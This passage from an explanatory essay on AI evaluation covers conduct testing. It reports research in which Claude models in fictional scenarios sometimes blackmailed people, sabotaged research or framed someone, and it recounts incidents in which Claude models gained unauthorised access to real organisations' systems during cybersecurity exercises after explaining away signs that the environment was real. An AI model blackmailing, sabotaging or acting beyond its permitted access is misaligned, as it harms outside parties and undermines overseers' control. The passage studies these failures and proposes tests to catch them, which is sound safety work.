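The two tracks also show why a company needs to know both how the ranking changes and how large the performance drop is. The planning teams mostly kept their order but lost 11 points on average, so someone choosing a planner could use the public ranking but would have found the public scores too high. An airline that already has its agent needs to know the performance drop.

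*Beyond Static Leaderboards* also reports results from a benchmark for predicting equipment failures. The success rate was 84.1 per cent for bearings and 42.7 per cent for motors, although the tasks had the same format. This is a good reason to report each type of equipment separately, but it doesn't prove that unfamiliarity caused the gap, because motors may be harder. Vague requests, worded as a machine operator might put them, lowered success from 80.6 to 48.6 per cent. That comparison is closer to a criterion for atypical circumstances, since it changes how people ask rather than which equipment they ask about.

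### Testing conduct as well as skill

An agent may complete a task in an unacceptable way. Testers can specify a test of conduct the same way as a test of skill, with a domain, a rule for what counts as misconduct and the share of cases in which it occurs. Kutasov and colleagues used fictional scenarios that give a model a strong goal and a chance to reach it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

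The Claude 4 models sometimes took that chance. Most of their training in good conduct had used ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this was enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents. In the terms used here, good conduct in the chat domain did not fully carry over to the agent domain.

The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented examples in which an assistant faced a temptation like the one in the test and resisted it. Misconduct on the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much data brought it down to about 1 per cent. But this kind of training did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

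Broader training generalised better. The researchers wrote conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself. Training on these conversations produced the same improvement on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model had the best overall audit score of the experimental models. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

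Training data don't work better merely because they differ more from the test. The researchers had Claude rewrite each response in the advice conversations to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, higher than after training on the first set of test-like cases. The experiments also come from one developer and mostly used its small and medium-sized models.

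The results still support the rule that a test stops being out-of-distribution for a stage of training once the developer has trained the model on similar cases in that stage. A low rate of misconduct then shows only that the training worked on those cases. To support any wider claim, the developer needs to test the model on situations kept out of training. It should therefore publish a list of the tests whose cases, or close imitations of them, it used in training.

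### A circumstance the tests had not covered

Held-out audits can also miss an important circumstance. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet. Some of the models treated clear signs of the real connection as part of the simulation.

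Anthropic had run cybersecurity exercises before releasing its models, but none that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted systems. A criterion for this circumstance could read: "The instructions call the environment a simulation, the agent finds evidence that it is real, and no permitted action completes the task." The expected behaviour would be to stop and report the problem. The criterion has to include all three conditions because a model that stops when a task is impossible, or when the environment is plainly real, may not stop when it can explain away the evidence that the environment is real.

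Investigators restarted models partway through the recorded runs with edited evidence, which produced something close to paired data. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, acted much the same when given clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the edited text hinted that nobody had authorised it.

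Anthropic also built a simulated version of the circumstance. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The test therefore can't establish how often they would take them on a real system, and testers can't responsibly use a real system to find out. Many of Anthropic's training environments are also simulations, which the company suggests may bias its models towards assuming that they are in one.

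Anthropic has since added such exercises to its standard tests and is adapting others to include very long runs, impossible tasks and several agents at once. It expects that gaps remain. Anthropic made this assessment itself, but the independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate the incidents with wide access to the records.

The airline could face a smaller version of the problem if an engineer connected its agent to the live booking system during a test. The airline's criterion could be "the instructions call the database a test copy, but the records include today's passengers". When this criterion is met, the agent should change nothing and ask a person. The airline can check this safely with a copy of the database that lists invented passengers under today's date.
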